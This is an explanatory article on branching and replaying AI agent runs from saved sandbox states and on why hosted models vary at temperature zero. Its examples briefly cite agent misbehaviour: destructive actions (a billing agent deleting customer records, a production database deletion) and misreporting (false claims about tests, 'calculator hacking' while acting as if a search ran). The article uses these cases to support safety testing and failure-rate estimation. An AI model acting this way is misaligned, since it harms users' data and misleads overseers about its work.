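# Replaying and branching AI agent runs: environment snapshots and nondeterministic inference

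## An agent run, and the reasons to return to its middle

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works through a task in repeated steps. Each step may change things such as a file, a database or an account on a website. Developers test agents by giving them tasks on an isolated computer and studying the record afterwards. When a long run goes wrong near its end, a tester often wants to return to the moment just before the mistake and rerun the agent from there many times to see how often the mistake recurs. To do this, the tester must restore both the model's input text and the computer's state at that moment, including any changes made by the agent's earlier commands.

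### The agent loop

A language model works on tokens, which are word pieces that the software encodes as numbers. From a sequence of tokens the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The software converts the scores to probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. This drawing is sampling, and a setting named temperature governs how much room it leaves to chance. If token i has the score z_i and the temperature is T, the probability of token i is

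exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

If there are only two candidate tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 73% at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero the formula no longer applies, and the software always picks the highest-scoring token.

A model's context is the sequence it receives before it writes a response. An ordinary program called the harness assembles the context and carries out the model's requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request, and sends them to an inference server, which runs the model and handles requests from many users. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a shell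 command that lists the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the earlier context and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model responds without a tool call.

A turn is one model response, together with the tool actions it triggers and their results. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for saving and restoring the computers that agents work on, counts turns the same way. Bolin uses "turn" more broadly, for everything between a user's message and the agent's final answer, which can include hundreds of tool calls.

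The full record of a run, with every prompt, model output, tool call and tool result in order, is its trajectory. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write it as a chain:

τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

Here C₁ is the opening context, G_k is the model's response at turn k, R_k is what the tools returned, and ⊕ joins one piece to the next. If the harness only appends, the context at any turn is the trajectory so far. But every model has a limit on the tokens it can handle in one call, and Bolin explains that Codex replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a shorter list of items that represents it. From then on the context and the trajectory differ, so a tester who wants to recover the context of a given turn needs to have saved a copy.

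The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine with its own files and running programs. The trajectory records what the commands printed, but much can change in the sandbox without appearing in any output. For this reason, Anthropic separates the transcript of a trial from its outcome in its definitions for agent evaluations. A transcript can end with "Your flight has been booked" while the database holds no reservation.

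*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method for training coding agents, treats the state of a run after t turns as a pair (e_t, h_t), where e_t is the environment and h_t is the context. The model's next response depends on h_t, and the effects of the commands in that response depend on e_t. A model that receives the right context in the wrong sandbox will therefore probably begin with a sensible step, but get back results that the original run would not have produced. The natural place to stop and save is between turns, because halfway through a turn the sandbox has already changed but the context does not yet reflect the change.

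### The billing script

A coding agent might take 40 turns to repair a billing script, which is an ordinary length for a run. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and counted 1.88 million tool calls, or about 31 per run. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, Wu and colleagues give an expected 117 turns per task.

By the end of turn 36, the agent has edited several files, installed a package, started a local database server and logged in to a remote payments test service. The service has issued a login token (a temporary pass, not a language model token) that is valid for 15 minutes. At turn 37, the agent sometimes deletes customer records. To measure how often, the tester wants to run 200 continuations from the end of turn 36. Everything up to that point is their shared prefix.

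Running the 40-turn task from the beginning 200 times takes 200 × 40 = 8,000 turns. If the tester has a snapshot (a saved copy of the sandbox's state) from the end of turn 36, they can branch from it, which means restoring that state and generating new continuations rather than rerunning the whole task or replaying recorded outputs. This requires the first 36 turns once and 200 four-turn endings, or 36 + 200 × 4 = 836 turns.

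In general, running n continuations of a T-turn run from turn k takes k + n(T − k) turns instead of nT. As n grows, the reduction approaches a factor of T / (T − k), which is 10 here; with 200 continuations it is 9.6. Early branch points save much less. From turn 20, the same 200 continuations would take 4,020 turns, about half as many as running each one from the start. Turns are a crude measure, since late turns have the longest contexts and take more computation. However, all 200 branches begin with exactly the same tokens, so an inference server can reuse its earlier computation, as Bolin describes. The count also leaves out the resources needed to save and restore the sandbox.

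Branching saves turns, but the more important reason to branch may well be that a fresh run might never reach the same turn 36. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs by the same agent on the same task and found that they diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory, even at temperature zero. For one of their agents, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature zero. A run that diverges at token 56 might repair the billing script without ever starting a database. If one fresh run in ten reaches a comparable decision, the tester can observe that decision 20 times in 8,000 turns of fresh runs, or 200 times in 836 turns of branching. However, because the branches all share one history, the tester learns little from them about how often the agent gets into that position.

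The awkward parts of this example are typical. The database server is a running program with data in memory, so copying only the files loses that data. The login is a bigger problem. Wu and colleagues measured a median of 3.34 seconds per turn. At that pace, 800 turns run one after another take about 45 minutes, three times the life of the login token. Running the branches in parallel avoids the wait, but then 200 copies of the agent present the same token to the same payments service at once.

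### What people use a saved moment for

The billing tester is trying to measure a rare failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses a similar example to argue that such failures matter. A single run that deletes a production database can do irreversible harm, however unlikely that is on any one attempt. The quantity to estimate is the probability of failure across all the continuations the model could produce from a fixed prompt. If the deletion has a 1% chance from turn 36, the probability of seeing it at least once in 200 continuations is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the chance is one in 10,000, that probability falls to about 2%. Measuring rare failures therefore takes many continuations, which makes a tenfold saving important.

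After the tester finds the deletion, a developer changes the model or its instructions and checks whether the fault is gone. Fresh runs are a poor test, because a run without a deletion may never have come near the decision to delete. In *MiRL*, Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to stop making certain recurring mistakes and checked the result from the middle of runs. For each of four kinds of mistake, they took 20 prefixes that ended just before the mistake and were not used in training, then sampled the model 16 times from each, before and after training. False claims about tests fell from 26.7% to 8.1% of samples according to one grading model, and from 29.8% to 11.7% according to another. The same check also revealed a side effect in a rival model that had been rewarded in training only for passing the task's tests. It printed binary files as text in 21.9% of samples,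 compared with 4.1% for the base model.

Tian and colleagues had no snapshots for returning to those moments, since saving one at every step would have taken too much storage. Instead, they reran the recorded commands in a fresh container and kept a prefix only if every command returned exactly the recorded output. Of 640 prefixes they had selected for training, 219 (34%) passed. The rest depended on the time, random numbers or the network.

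A saved moment also lets a developer compare two models on the same decision. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues do this at OpenAI with real conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They keep each conversation up to a user's message, have an unreleased model write the next response, and count misbehaviour per 100,000 turns. OpenAI's Alignment Blog describes a version in which five models each rewrote the last response in the same roughly 100,000 public conversations, so differences between the models cannot come from differences in what users asked.

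In plain chat, the text is nearly the whole state. Agents are harder, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, because a typical run can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on things outside the conversation, and reconstructing those things exactly can be infeasible. Even in chat, continuing from a slightly wrong setting can evidently give a badly wrong estimate of how often a fault occurs. For "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, and the released model produced 35.2. They trace most of their largest errors to mismatches between the test setup and the live one, and comparatively little to the choice of conversations.

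Training probably drives most of the engineering now. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, and the training strengthens whatever the successful attempts did. One bad step can spoil hours of good work on a long task, and in the common methods that compare attempts with each other, the model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails. Liu and colleagues save the files and the context together after every turn and resume failed attempts from an earlier point. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks, this raised the share that Claude Sonnet 5 solved from 46.9% with a single attempt to 82.3%. Across the models they tried, resuming beat four independent attempts and used 32–52% as many tokens. The comparison favours branching somewhat, because the resumed attempts could use feedback from the tests that the earlier ones had failed. When they trained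 a model on such branched runs, the time per training step fell by 39.5%. Tree search, in which a program tries several next steps from one state and returns to the more promising ones, relies even more on saved states. In the search experiments of *DeltaBox* (2026), another system for saving and restoring sandboxes, each expansion of the tree involves a save and a restore.

Another reason is to recover from a failure without repeating the first hundred turns. A sandbox may crash, or a cloud provider may reclaim a cheap machine at short notice. Wu and colleagues injected one failure at a random point into each of 50 tasks that the agent had previously solved. The agent still solved all of them by starting over, but the median time to a solution rose by a factor of 1.55 with a live model and 1.81 when they replayed recorded model outputs.

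These uses have different requirements for a restored state. After a crash, the agent only needs to be able to finish the job, even if it takes a slightly different route than it would have. But if 6 of the billing tester's 200 branches delete customer records, the tester wants to conclude that the original run, at the end of turn 36, had about a 3% chance of deleting them. That conclusion requires each branch to be faithful, meaning that its possible continuations have the same probabilities as those of the original run at that point.

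Even careful engineering does not guarantee that a restored run will continue as the original would have. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes a training method for agents that operate graphical interfaces. The method starts several independent branches from a single saved state, which includes browser memory, and uses consistency tests to compare what the agent sees before and after a restore. The tests catch visible faults, but they cannot prove that the two states are equivalent or that later steps will be identical once outside services are involved. When can a continuation from a saved state stand in for a continuation of the original run?

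## What re-execution, playback and branching each preserve

What a continuation preserves depends first on how the tester produced it. The word "replay" is little help here because people use it for quite different operations. In LangChain's *use time travel*, a manual page for the agent framework LangGraph, "replay" means resuming from a saved point and calling the model again, possibly with different results. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) uses the word for nearly the opposite. The debugger it describes, rr, takes a program through a recorded run again with the same values in memory at every step. This section therefore uses the separate names re-execution, playback and branching.

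### Three operations

Re-execution means running the task again from the start in the hope of getting the same trajectory. The billing tester would give the agent the same request in a fresh copy of the original sandbox and hope to reach the same turn 36. This works only if the model chooses the same tokens, the commands print the same output, and the payments service responds as it did before. If each turn had a 98% chance of repeating exactly, given that all earlier turns had done so, all 36 would repeat in 0.98³⁶, or about 48%, of runs. At 90% per turn, all 36 would repeat in about 2% of runs.

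Playback means feeding back recorded outputs instead of producing them anew. O'Callahan and colleagues draw a boundary around a program and record everything that crosses into it, along with any source of chance inside it, such as the exact moment of an interruption. They then rerun the program on the recorded inputs, and the computation inside the boundary repeats because processors are mostly deterministic. During playback, their tool, rr, writes the recorded results of the program's file operations into its memory instead of performing those operations.

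For an agent, the natural boundary is around the harness, with model responses and tool results crossing it as inputs. With a complete log, the billing tester can step through all 40 turns without an inference server, a database or the payments service. However, playback can only show what is in the log. If a developer rewrites the agent's instructions to forbid deletions, the log contains no response to the new instructions.

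Branching, which restores a saved state and continues from there, needs only the state at one moment and doesn't fix what happens afterwards. Planning theory formalizes the contrast with re-execution. In *Efficient Local Planning with Linear Function Approximation*, Yin, Hao and colleagues (2021) distinguish "online access" to a simulator, where a program can only reset it to the start, from "local access", where it can also return to any state it has already visited. "Random access" lets the program start from any state it can describe. They consider this often impractical because an invented state may be impossible, such as two solid objects overlapping in a robot-arm simulation. A tester who writes a 36-turn history by hand runs a similar risk, since the text may describe files that the sandbox doesn't contain.

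Some software combines playback and branching. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) study systems in which several model-driven agents work together. Their software restarts such a system and intercepts each request to a model or tool. Up to a chosen point, it returns the recorded result if the request matches the log and stops the replay if it doesn't. From that point on, the models and tools run live. Playback rebuilds the context, but it doesn't rerun commands whose results come from the log. On the billing task, the model's context at turn 37 would indicate that a database server was running, but nobody would have started one in the new sandbox. The tester would still need to restore the sandbox separately.

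Luan and colleagues compared re-execution with playback followed by live execution on 536 failed runs of web tasks, with the model at temperature zero. Re-execution reproduced the original failure in 68% of attempts, and playback did so in 81%. The same failure appeared in all three attempts for 41% of cases with re-execution and 52% with playback. Most of the played-back prefixes had only two or three recorded events, and playback's advantage for these was 9.8 percentage points, compared with 25.7 points for prefixes of nine or more events. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, which adds some error, but an audit of 72 judgments confirmed only five mistakes, all reproductions that the model had missed.

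Luan and colleagues also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 failed at least once. This is another reason to distrust a fresh run that succeeds after a supposed fix. In one case, the original run failed to find weather records for a question about how often it snows in Chicago on New Year's Eve. A rerun counted as a repair when it gave the accepted answer, 30%, from general historical patterns, but it still had none of those records.

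### The state at a turn

To judge a branch, the tester needs a list of everything that could affect what happens next. The pair used by Liu and colleagues, environment and context, leaves out the source of the model's random choices. It also treats the sandbox and the rest of the world as one thing, although a tester can save only the sandbox. Writing the state after turn t in four parts avoids both problems:

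s_t = (h_t, r_t, e_t, w_t)

| Part | In the billing task after turn 36 | Treatment in a branch |
|---|---|---|
| Context tokens, h | The instructions, the request and whatever the harness has kept of 36 turns | Feed in the saved copy |
| Sampler state, r | The position in a sequence of pseudo-random numbers | Start a new sequence |
| Sandbox state, e | The edited files, the installed package and the running database server | Restore the snapshot |
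| Outside world, w | The payments service, including its record of the login token | Usually accept it as it is now |

A network connection between the sandbox and the outside world has one end in each, so a snapshot can save only the sandbox's end. The restore procedure in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* closes all such connections, and each branch then opens its own.

The sampler usually draws tokens with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is fully determined by its internal state. A seed is a number that sets the starting state. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary between runs, explains that the sampler divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. The sampler then picks the token whose segment contains the next pseudo-random number.

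Hydari and Iqbal show that sampling can be exactly repeatable. If two copies of a model have the same context and the same random number generator state, and their arithmetic is identical, they compute the same probabilities, draw the same number and pick the same token. Each copy appends that token and its generator advances by the same amount, so the contexts and generator states still match. The same reasoning applies to every later token.

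The billing tester therefore shouldn't restore everything. If all four parts were restored perfectly and the arithmetic never varied, all 200 branches would be identical. Whether to save the seed depends on what should make the branches differ. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes snapshots that include a random seed for deterministic continuation, but its branches differ because the tester changes what a simulated user says. The billing tester wants the model's own choices to vary, so each branch needs a fresh seed.

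Testers often cannot control the seed. Akewar and Ranjan (2026), in *RippleCP*, could not set one in the Codex agent they used, so they repeated each comparison. They measured how much a saved state shortens recovery after a failure. The first saved state preserved 156.5 seconds of work but shortened recovery by only 100.0 seconds. The second preserved another 41.8 seconds of work but did not measurably shorten recovery any further. An agent that has lost work redoes it in a new way, which can be quicker than the first. The sample was small, with 12 tasks of three or four steps each, but the results illustrate how a new continuation differs from a repeat of the old one.

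Hydari and Iqbal sort the variation in agents into six layers, from token sampling to effects on a business. For replay, these reduce to sampling, state and numerics. A fixed seed controls sampling. State covers whatever the model, harness and tools read, including retrieved documents, databases and the clock, and can be controlled by freezing it, snapshotting it or playing back a recording. Numerics means the rounding in the inference server's arithmetic, which can change with the other requests the server is handling, even when the seed is fixed.

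Re-execution has to control sampling, state and numerics at every turn. Playback of a complete log avoids these problems because it runs neither the model nor the tools. Branching has to start from the right state and let sampling vary. It can also tolerate some variation in the numerics, but how much depends on what counts as a good branch.

### Faithful branches and the error in a rate

Let P be the probability distribution over continuations of the original run from the end of turn 36, and let Q be the distribution over continuations of the branches. A continuation c is the whole remaining sequence of model responses and tool results. The branch is faithful if

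P(c) = Q(c) for every continuation c.

The original run continued only once, so P describes what could have happened under the same conditions with different random draws.

Bitwise equality is a different requirement because it means reproducing one particular continuation bit for bit. Two hundred faithful branches may all differ from each other and from the original ending. Conversely, if the original run deleted the customer records, 200 perfect repeats will all delete them too, even if the chance of a deletion at that point was only 3%.

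Some systems depart from P on purpose. When all the initial attempts at a task have failed, Liu and colleagues start each branch with a new turn that the model wrote after seeing feedback on those failures. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores an earlier context and then adds a summary of what went wrong in later turns. Both changes make sense when the aim is to finish the task, but the success rate of such branches doesn't estimate what the original run would have done.

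Exact equality is a lot to ask for, so the tester needs a measure of how far Q is from P. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max_A |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ_c |P(c) − Q(c)|

Here an event A is any set of continuations, such as all those in which the agent deletes customer records. The factor of ½ is needed because any probability that Q adds to some continuations must come out of others, so the sum counts each shift twice.

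Suppose the agent could only repair the script, delete records or give up. If P gives these continuations probabilities of 90%, 3% and 7%, and Q gives them 88%, 4% and 8%, the differences are 2, 1 and 1 percentage points. Half their sum is 2 points, so the distance is 0.02.

Deleting records is one event among all those that the maximum covers. If F is that failure, it follows immediately that

|P(F) − Q(F)| ≤ TV(P, Q).

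The same bound holds for any other failure, including one that the tester only thinks of later.

Whether a distance of 0.02 is small enough depends on how likely the failure was in the original run. If the original chance was 30%, the rate in the branches must lie between 28% and 32%. That difference is harmless in practice, since with 200 branches chance alone gives the estimate a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. But if the original chance was 0.1%, the rate in the branches can be anything from zero to 2.1%, which is 21 times the original rate. Running more branches makes the estimate of Q(F) more precise but doesn't bring Q(F) any closer to P(F). To guarantee that the branches reproduce a 0.1% rate to within a tenth of its value, the distance would have to be at most 0.0001.

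The forecast of calculator hacking by Williams and colleagues was wrong by a factor of about twenty. Even a total variation distance of just over 0.0003 is enough to allow an error of that size.

The bound describes the worst case. A distance of 0.02 might come entirely from differences in how the agent words its comments, with no effect on deletions. So a large distance doesn't prove that an estimated rate is wrong, but it does mean the tester needs some other reason to trust the rate.

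Distance can also build up over a continuation. Suppose that, after any shared history, the distributions of the next turn are at most ε apart in total variation distance. The two processes can then be paired so that the probability of them first differing at any given turn is at most ε. Over m turns, the probability that they differ at all is at most mε, which also bounds the total variation distance between the whole continuations. With ε = 0.005, the bound is 0.02 for the four turns after turn 36 and 0.10 for the twenty turns after turn 20. A later branch point leaves fewer turns, so each turn can differ more under the same total bound.

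### Why branching does not need deterministic inference

Nondeterministic inference may look like an obstacle to every kind of replay. If the server can't be relied on to give the same response twice, how can a tester return to turn 36? For branching, there is a fairly simple argument that it doesn't matter:

1. The tokens that the model produced in turns 1 to 36 are now data. They are a list of numbers in a file.
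2. The tester can feed these numbers into the model verbatim. The model computes its next scores from the sequence it receives, whether it generated that sequence a moment ago or the software read it from a disk.
3. Nondeterminism in the server therefore can't change the prefix. It acts only on the tokens from turn 37 onwards.
4. The tester wants a random sample of those tokens anyway.

Re-execution has no such protection, because it generates the first 36 turns again and any of them can differ. Luan and colleagues also distinguish the played-back prefix from the new part, and their guarantee for the prefix doesn't require the new part to be deterministic. In their experiments, every reused prefix matched the recording exactly. In one case, three attempts with identical prefixes still produced three different unsupported answers, with no tool call between the prefix and the answer. This variation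 makes it harder to reproduce a particular failure, but testers need it to measure how often a failure occurs.

The argument holds if the tester has the exact tokens, as step 2 assumes. But re-encoding a transcript saved as text may produce different tokens, and some providers don't return all of the model's reasoning. The branch then starts from a different context, and the effect on its continuations may not be small.

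Step 4 makes an unstated assumption about numerics. The tester wants random continuations from the right distribution, which depends partly on the server's rounding. The size of the effect depends on the temperature. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, and rounding shifts one score by 0.001, the higher-scoring token's probability at temperature 1 moves from 73% by about 0.02 percentage points. At temperature zero, the same shift changes nothing. But if the two scores were within 0.001 of each other, the shift could reverse their order, and a token's probability would jump from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, then, the numerics are the only source of variety in the model's responses, and a tester who changes the conditions may change the distribution completely at a near-tie.

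The branches therefore have to run under the same range of serving conditions as the original run. This can fail if, for example, the original shared a busy server with other users' requests, while the 200 branches run together at night and mostly share batches with each other. The difference probably matters little at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 it could determine which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen.

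A provider may also replace the model or change its serving software between the original run and the branches. The branches then sample from a different distribution, and averaging over more of them will not recover the original one.

The argument also applies only to the context. In another of Luan and colleagues' cases, the replay reproduced the tokens exactly, but Wikipedia's API returned a "too many requests" error where the original run had received a normal response. Similarly, a perfect copy of the context doesn't help the billing tester if the login token has expired by turn 37. A replay therefore needs separate evidence that the sandbox and the outside services match the original run.

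### Which purposes need an exact repeat

A faithful branch is enough to estimate a rate and to answer some questions about causes. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) looks for the step that led to a failure by redrawing one step at a time. Each time, Shah keeps everything before that step fixed, runs the agent forward many times and measures how often the bad outcome recurs, with a confidence interval. Redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it, so even a harmless early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which redrawing still clearly changes the outcome. If redrawing turn 37 of the billing task usually prevents the deletion and redrawing turn 38 never does, turn 37 is the decisive step. Shah validated the method on small artificial models with known causes, and the demonstrations use simulated tools, so they don't address how to restore real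 ones.

Debugging a particular failure is different because the developer needs to reproduce that exact failure. If the harness misread a tool call at turn 37, a new continuation may never contain the same odd text. Playback reproduces it every time, even if the model is nondeterministic. O'Callahan and colleagues built rr for this kind of debugging, and they list hard-to-reproduce test failures and forensic analysis of deployed systems among the uses of recording. Hydari and Iqbal recommend seeded runs for similar diagnostic work, but they advise measuring a deployed agent's behaviour over many runs.

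Playback can't verify a company's claim that a certain model produced a published trajectory, because it only repeats what the company recorded. To check the claim bit for bit, an auditor has to run the model again and get the same tokens. The auditor can do this one turn at a time, feeding in the recorded context for each turn, so that a mismatch at turn 5 doesn't affect the check of turn 6. But a mismatch proves little if a server running the claimed model might also have produced it. Hosted models vary even at temperature zero, so Shah's tool reports how often replayed actions match the recorded ones instead of claiming that a run is reproducible. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed did replay exactly.

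## Why the same prompt gives different text at temperature zero

Hosted models often give different text for the same prompt at temperature zero, even though the software always picks the highest-scoring token. The main cause is rounding. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests in the group affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Adding them in a different order can give a slightly different rounded result. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens have almost the same score, it can change which one the software picks.

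### Rounding and the order of a sum

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent for the scale. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It rounds 1000 + 4 to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1008 to 1010:

(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000, but 1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010.

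BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run language models, is about this coarse. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the total is 1.0078 if the two small numbers come first. If the 1 comes second, rounding removes both small numbers and the total is 1. In a 32-bit format, both orders give the same total.

Longer sums have more possible results, depending on the order in which the numbers are added. In a September 2025 article, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab described adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The exact total was zero, but the computer produced 102 different answers.

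A model's scores depend on a huge number of such sums. In a matrix multiplication, each output is a sum of products, Σ_k w_k x_k, often with thousands of terms. Normalisation, which rescales a list of numbers, uses the sum of their squares. Attention, which combines information from different tokens, adds up contributions from the whole context so far. A change in the last digit of any of these sums passes into later layers and can alter the final scores.

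### How other users' requests change a token

Inference servers usually run on GPUs, chips with many cores that calculate in parallel. A kernel is a routine that carries out one operation on a GPU. When a batch is large, it contains enough separate sums for each core to compute whole sums by itself. Doing the same with a small batch would leave some cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum into pieces, sends the pieces to different cores and combines the partial results.

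Splitting a sum across cores changes the order of addition. If every result is rounded to three significant digits, a single core that adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4 from left to right gets 1000. If one core adds the first two numbers and another adds the last two, the partial sums are 1000 and 8, and the total is 1010. Kernels may also use different hardware instructions for small batches, and these can add numbers in another order.

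Thinking Machines Lab shows the effect by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. Mathematically, the other rows are irrelevant, but the two results for that row differ by as much as 1,669. The example exaggerates the problem because its inputs run from −1,000 to 1,000, so individual products can reach a million. The same thing happens on a smaller scale inside a model.

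The batch depends on traffic. Requests join and leave it as they start and finish, and a user has no control over other users' requests. The request for turn 37 of the billing task might share a batch with three others at night and forty at midday.

The rounding difference can change the text only when the two best scores are close. If the change of batch moves each score by at most ε, the two can swap order only if they were within 2ε of each other. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run of the same prompt put "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap between the two scores had shrunk from about 0.125 to almost nothing. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so this is the smallest change the format can represent for scores of that size.

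Such flips are rare at any one token. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared requests in batches of different sizes with a reference run that added numbers in a fixed order. Across five models and three benchmarks, the token changed at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps, counting only steps up to the first difference between the texts. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was 0.48% on maths problems. If flips at that rate were independent, a 300-token answer would have about a 76% chance of containing at least one.

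The new token is nearly always one the model had ranked near the top. For four of the five models, it was among the top three candidates in every case. For the fifth, a reasoning model, only 77% of the replacements were in the top three. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measures the gap between the top two scores in a much smaller model. Moving from a batch of one to a batch of 32 changed 62 of 32,640 tokens. All 62 were at steps where the gap was less than 0.05, and only 4.3% of steps had a gap that small.

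At least in the models that Chu and colleagues tested, long answers diverge more often because they contain more near-ties, and rounding errors don't seem to grow before the first changed token. They tracked the intermediate results that a server stores for each token and compared them with a reference run. The difference stayed flat until the first changed token, where it jumped by a factor of more than 40 in Llama-3.1-8B. By contrast, *LLM-42* (2026), which describes a way of making inference repeatable, attributes the problem partly to small drifts that propagate from one step to the next.

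### Why random thread timing is mostly not the cause

Thinking Machines Lab considers a common explanation of this problem mistaken. The explanation is that GPU cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, so the numbers are added in an unpredictable order too. The lab quotes a passage from Yuan and colleagues as an example.

The account would be right if every core added its result to a shared total as soon as it finished, an operation called an atomic add. Some kernels use atomic adds, but the typical forward pass, the calculation that turns a context into scores, doesn't. Often each core can compute complete sums by itself. When a kernel does split a sum, it can store the partial results and combine them in a fixed order, regardless of which core finishes first, with little loss of speed.

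A simple test supports this. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits each time, even though the multiplication involved a lot of parallel work and rounding.

"Determinism" can refer to two different properties. A calculation is run-to-run deterministic if the same inputs always give the same result. It is batch-invariant if the result for one request doesn't depend on which or how many other requests share its batch. Typical inference servers are run-to-run deterministic but not batch-invariant. If someone could resend every user's requests in the same groupings, the server would repeat all its answers, but a single user can resend only their own requests.

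Later measurements support this. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran every sequence alone twice before trying it in a batch, and the two solo runs always produced the same tokens. In *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), repeating entire workloads with the reuse of stored prompt calculations switched off gave identical outputs, including the probability of every token.

The timing explanation can apply to some kernels that split sums and to operations that combine results from several GPUs, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding et al., 2025). Thinking Machines Lab's article leaves sums across GPUs out of its argument. But it points out that servers running on CPUs or Google's TPUs also give different answers when the batch changes, so thread timing can't be the general cause.

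### One thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The answers included 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and the other 8 with "New York City". Those 8 answers produced at most 8 of the 80 distinct texts, so the 992 must have split later into at least 72.

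At temperature zero, the 992 to 8 split shows how often conditions on the server put one token ahead of the other, not the model's own probabilities. Those probabilities were probably much closer together than 99.2% and 0.8%, because rounding is very unlikely to reverse the order of two values that far apart. For the same reason, if a tester ran the billing agent at temperature zero and 8 of 1,000 branches deleted records, that 0.8% would reflect the server's traffic at least as much as the model.

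The best evidence that the batch was responsible is what happened when Thinking Machines Lab switched to batch-invariant kernels: all 1,000 answers were identical.

A smaller test can easily miss the effect. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports running one prompt at temperature zero in five settings: alone, with 7, 31 or 127 copies of itself, and in a mixed batch with 127 other requests. Only the batch of 8 produced different text, starting at token 58, so comparing just the solo run with the batch of 128 would have shown no difference.

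Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found that batch size affected the scores in some cases but not others. With sequences of 384 tokens, a batch of 8 or 16 changed the gap between the top two scores at more than half of all steps, while a batch of 32 changed nothing. With 512 tokens, none of the three batch sizes changed anything. This would make sense if a kernel has only a few ways to divide up a sum and sometimes uses the same one for two different shapes. These results come from one small model on one type of GPU, so they can't be used to predict which lengths will matter on other servers. But getting the same output twice is weak evidence that a server is repeatable unless the tester has varied both the batch size and the length.

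### Other things that change the arithmetic

A batch-invariant server can still give different answers after a change of hardware or software, because new chips and new kernels may add numbers in a different order. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) notes that different versions of NVIDIA's A100 agreed bit for bit, while the RTX A6000 added in another order. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) points out that, according to the documentation for NVIDIA's cuDNN library, no routine guarantees identical bits across chip architectures. It also cites earlier work in which a new software version alone changed a model's accuracy on identical hardware.

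**Splitting a model across GPUs.** Large models often don't fit on one GPU, so servers divide each layer's matrices among several. Some of these divisions split the sums, so each GPU computes a partial total and the totals are then added together. The order of addition therefore depends on the number of GPUs. Zhang and colleagues tested 12 setups, combining one, two, four or eight GPUs with three batch sizes. On a set of competition maths problems, Qwen3-8B gave 12 different answers to every prompt, one per setup. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the average to 7.87 different answers per prompt. With these kernels, batch size no longer affected the answers on one GPU or on two, but the answers from one GPU still differed from those from two. A provider that moves a model from four GPUs to eight can thus change its output even though the model is the same.

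Many large models use **mixture-of-experts** layers, which contain groups of sub-networks called experts. In each of these layers, a router scores the experts and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied for the last spot among those chosen, a rounding difference can change which one processes the token, and the result may then change by much more than a rounding error.

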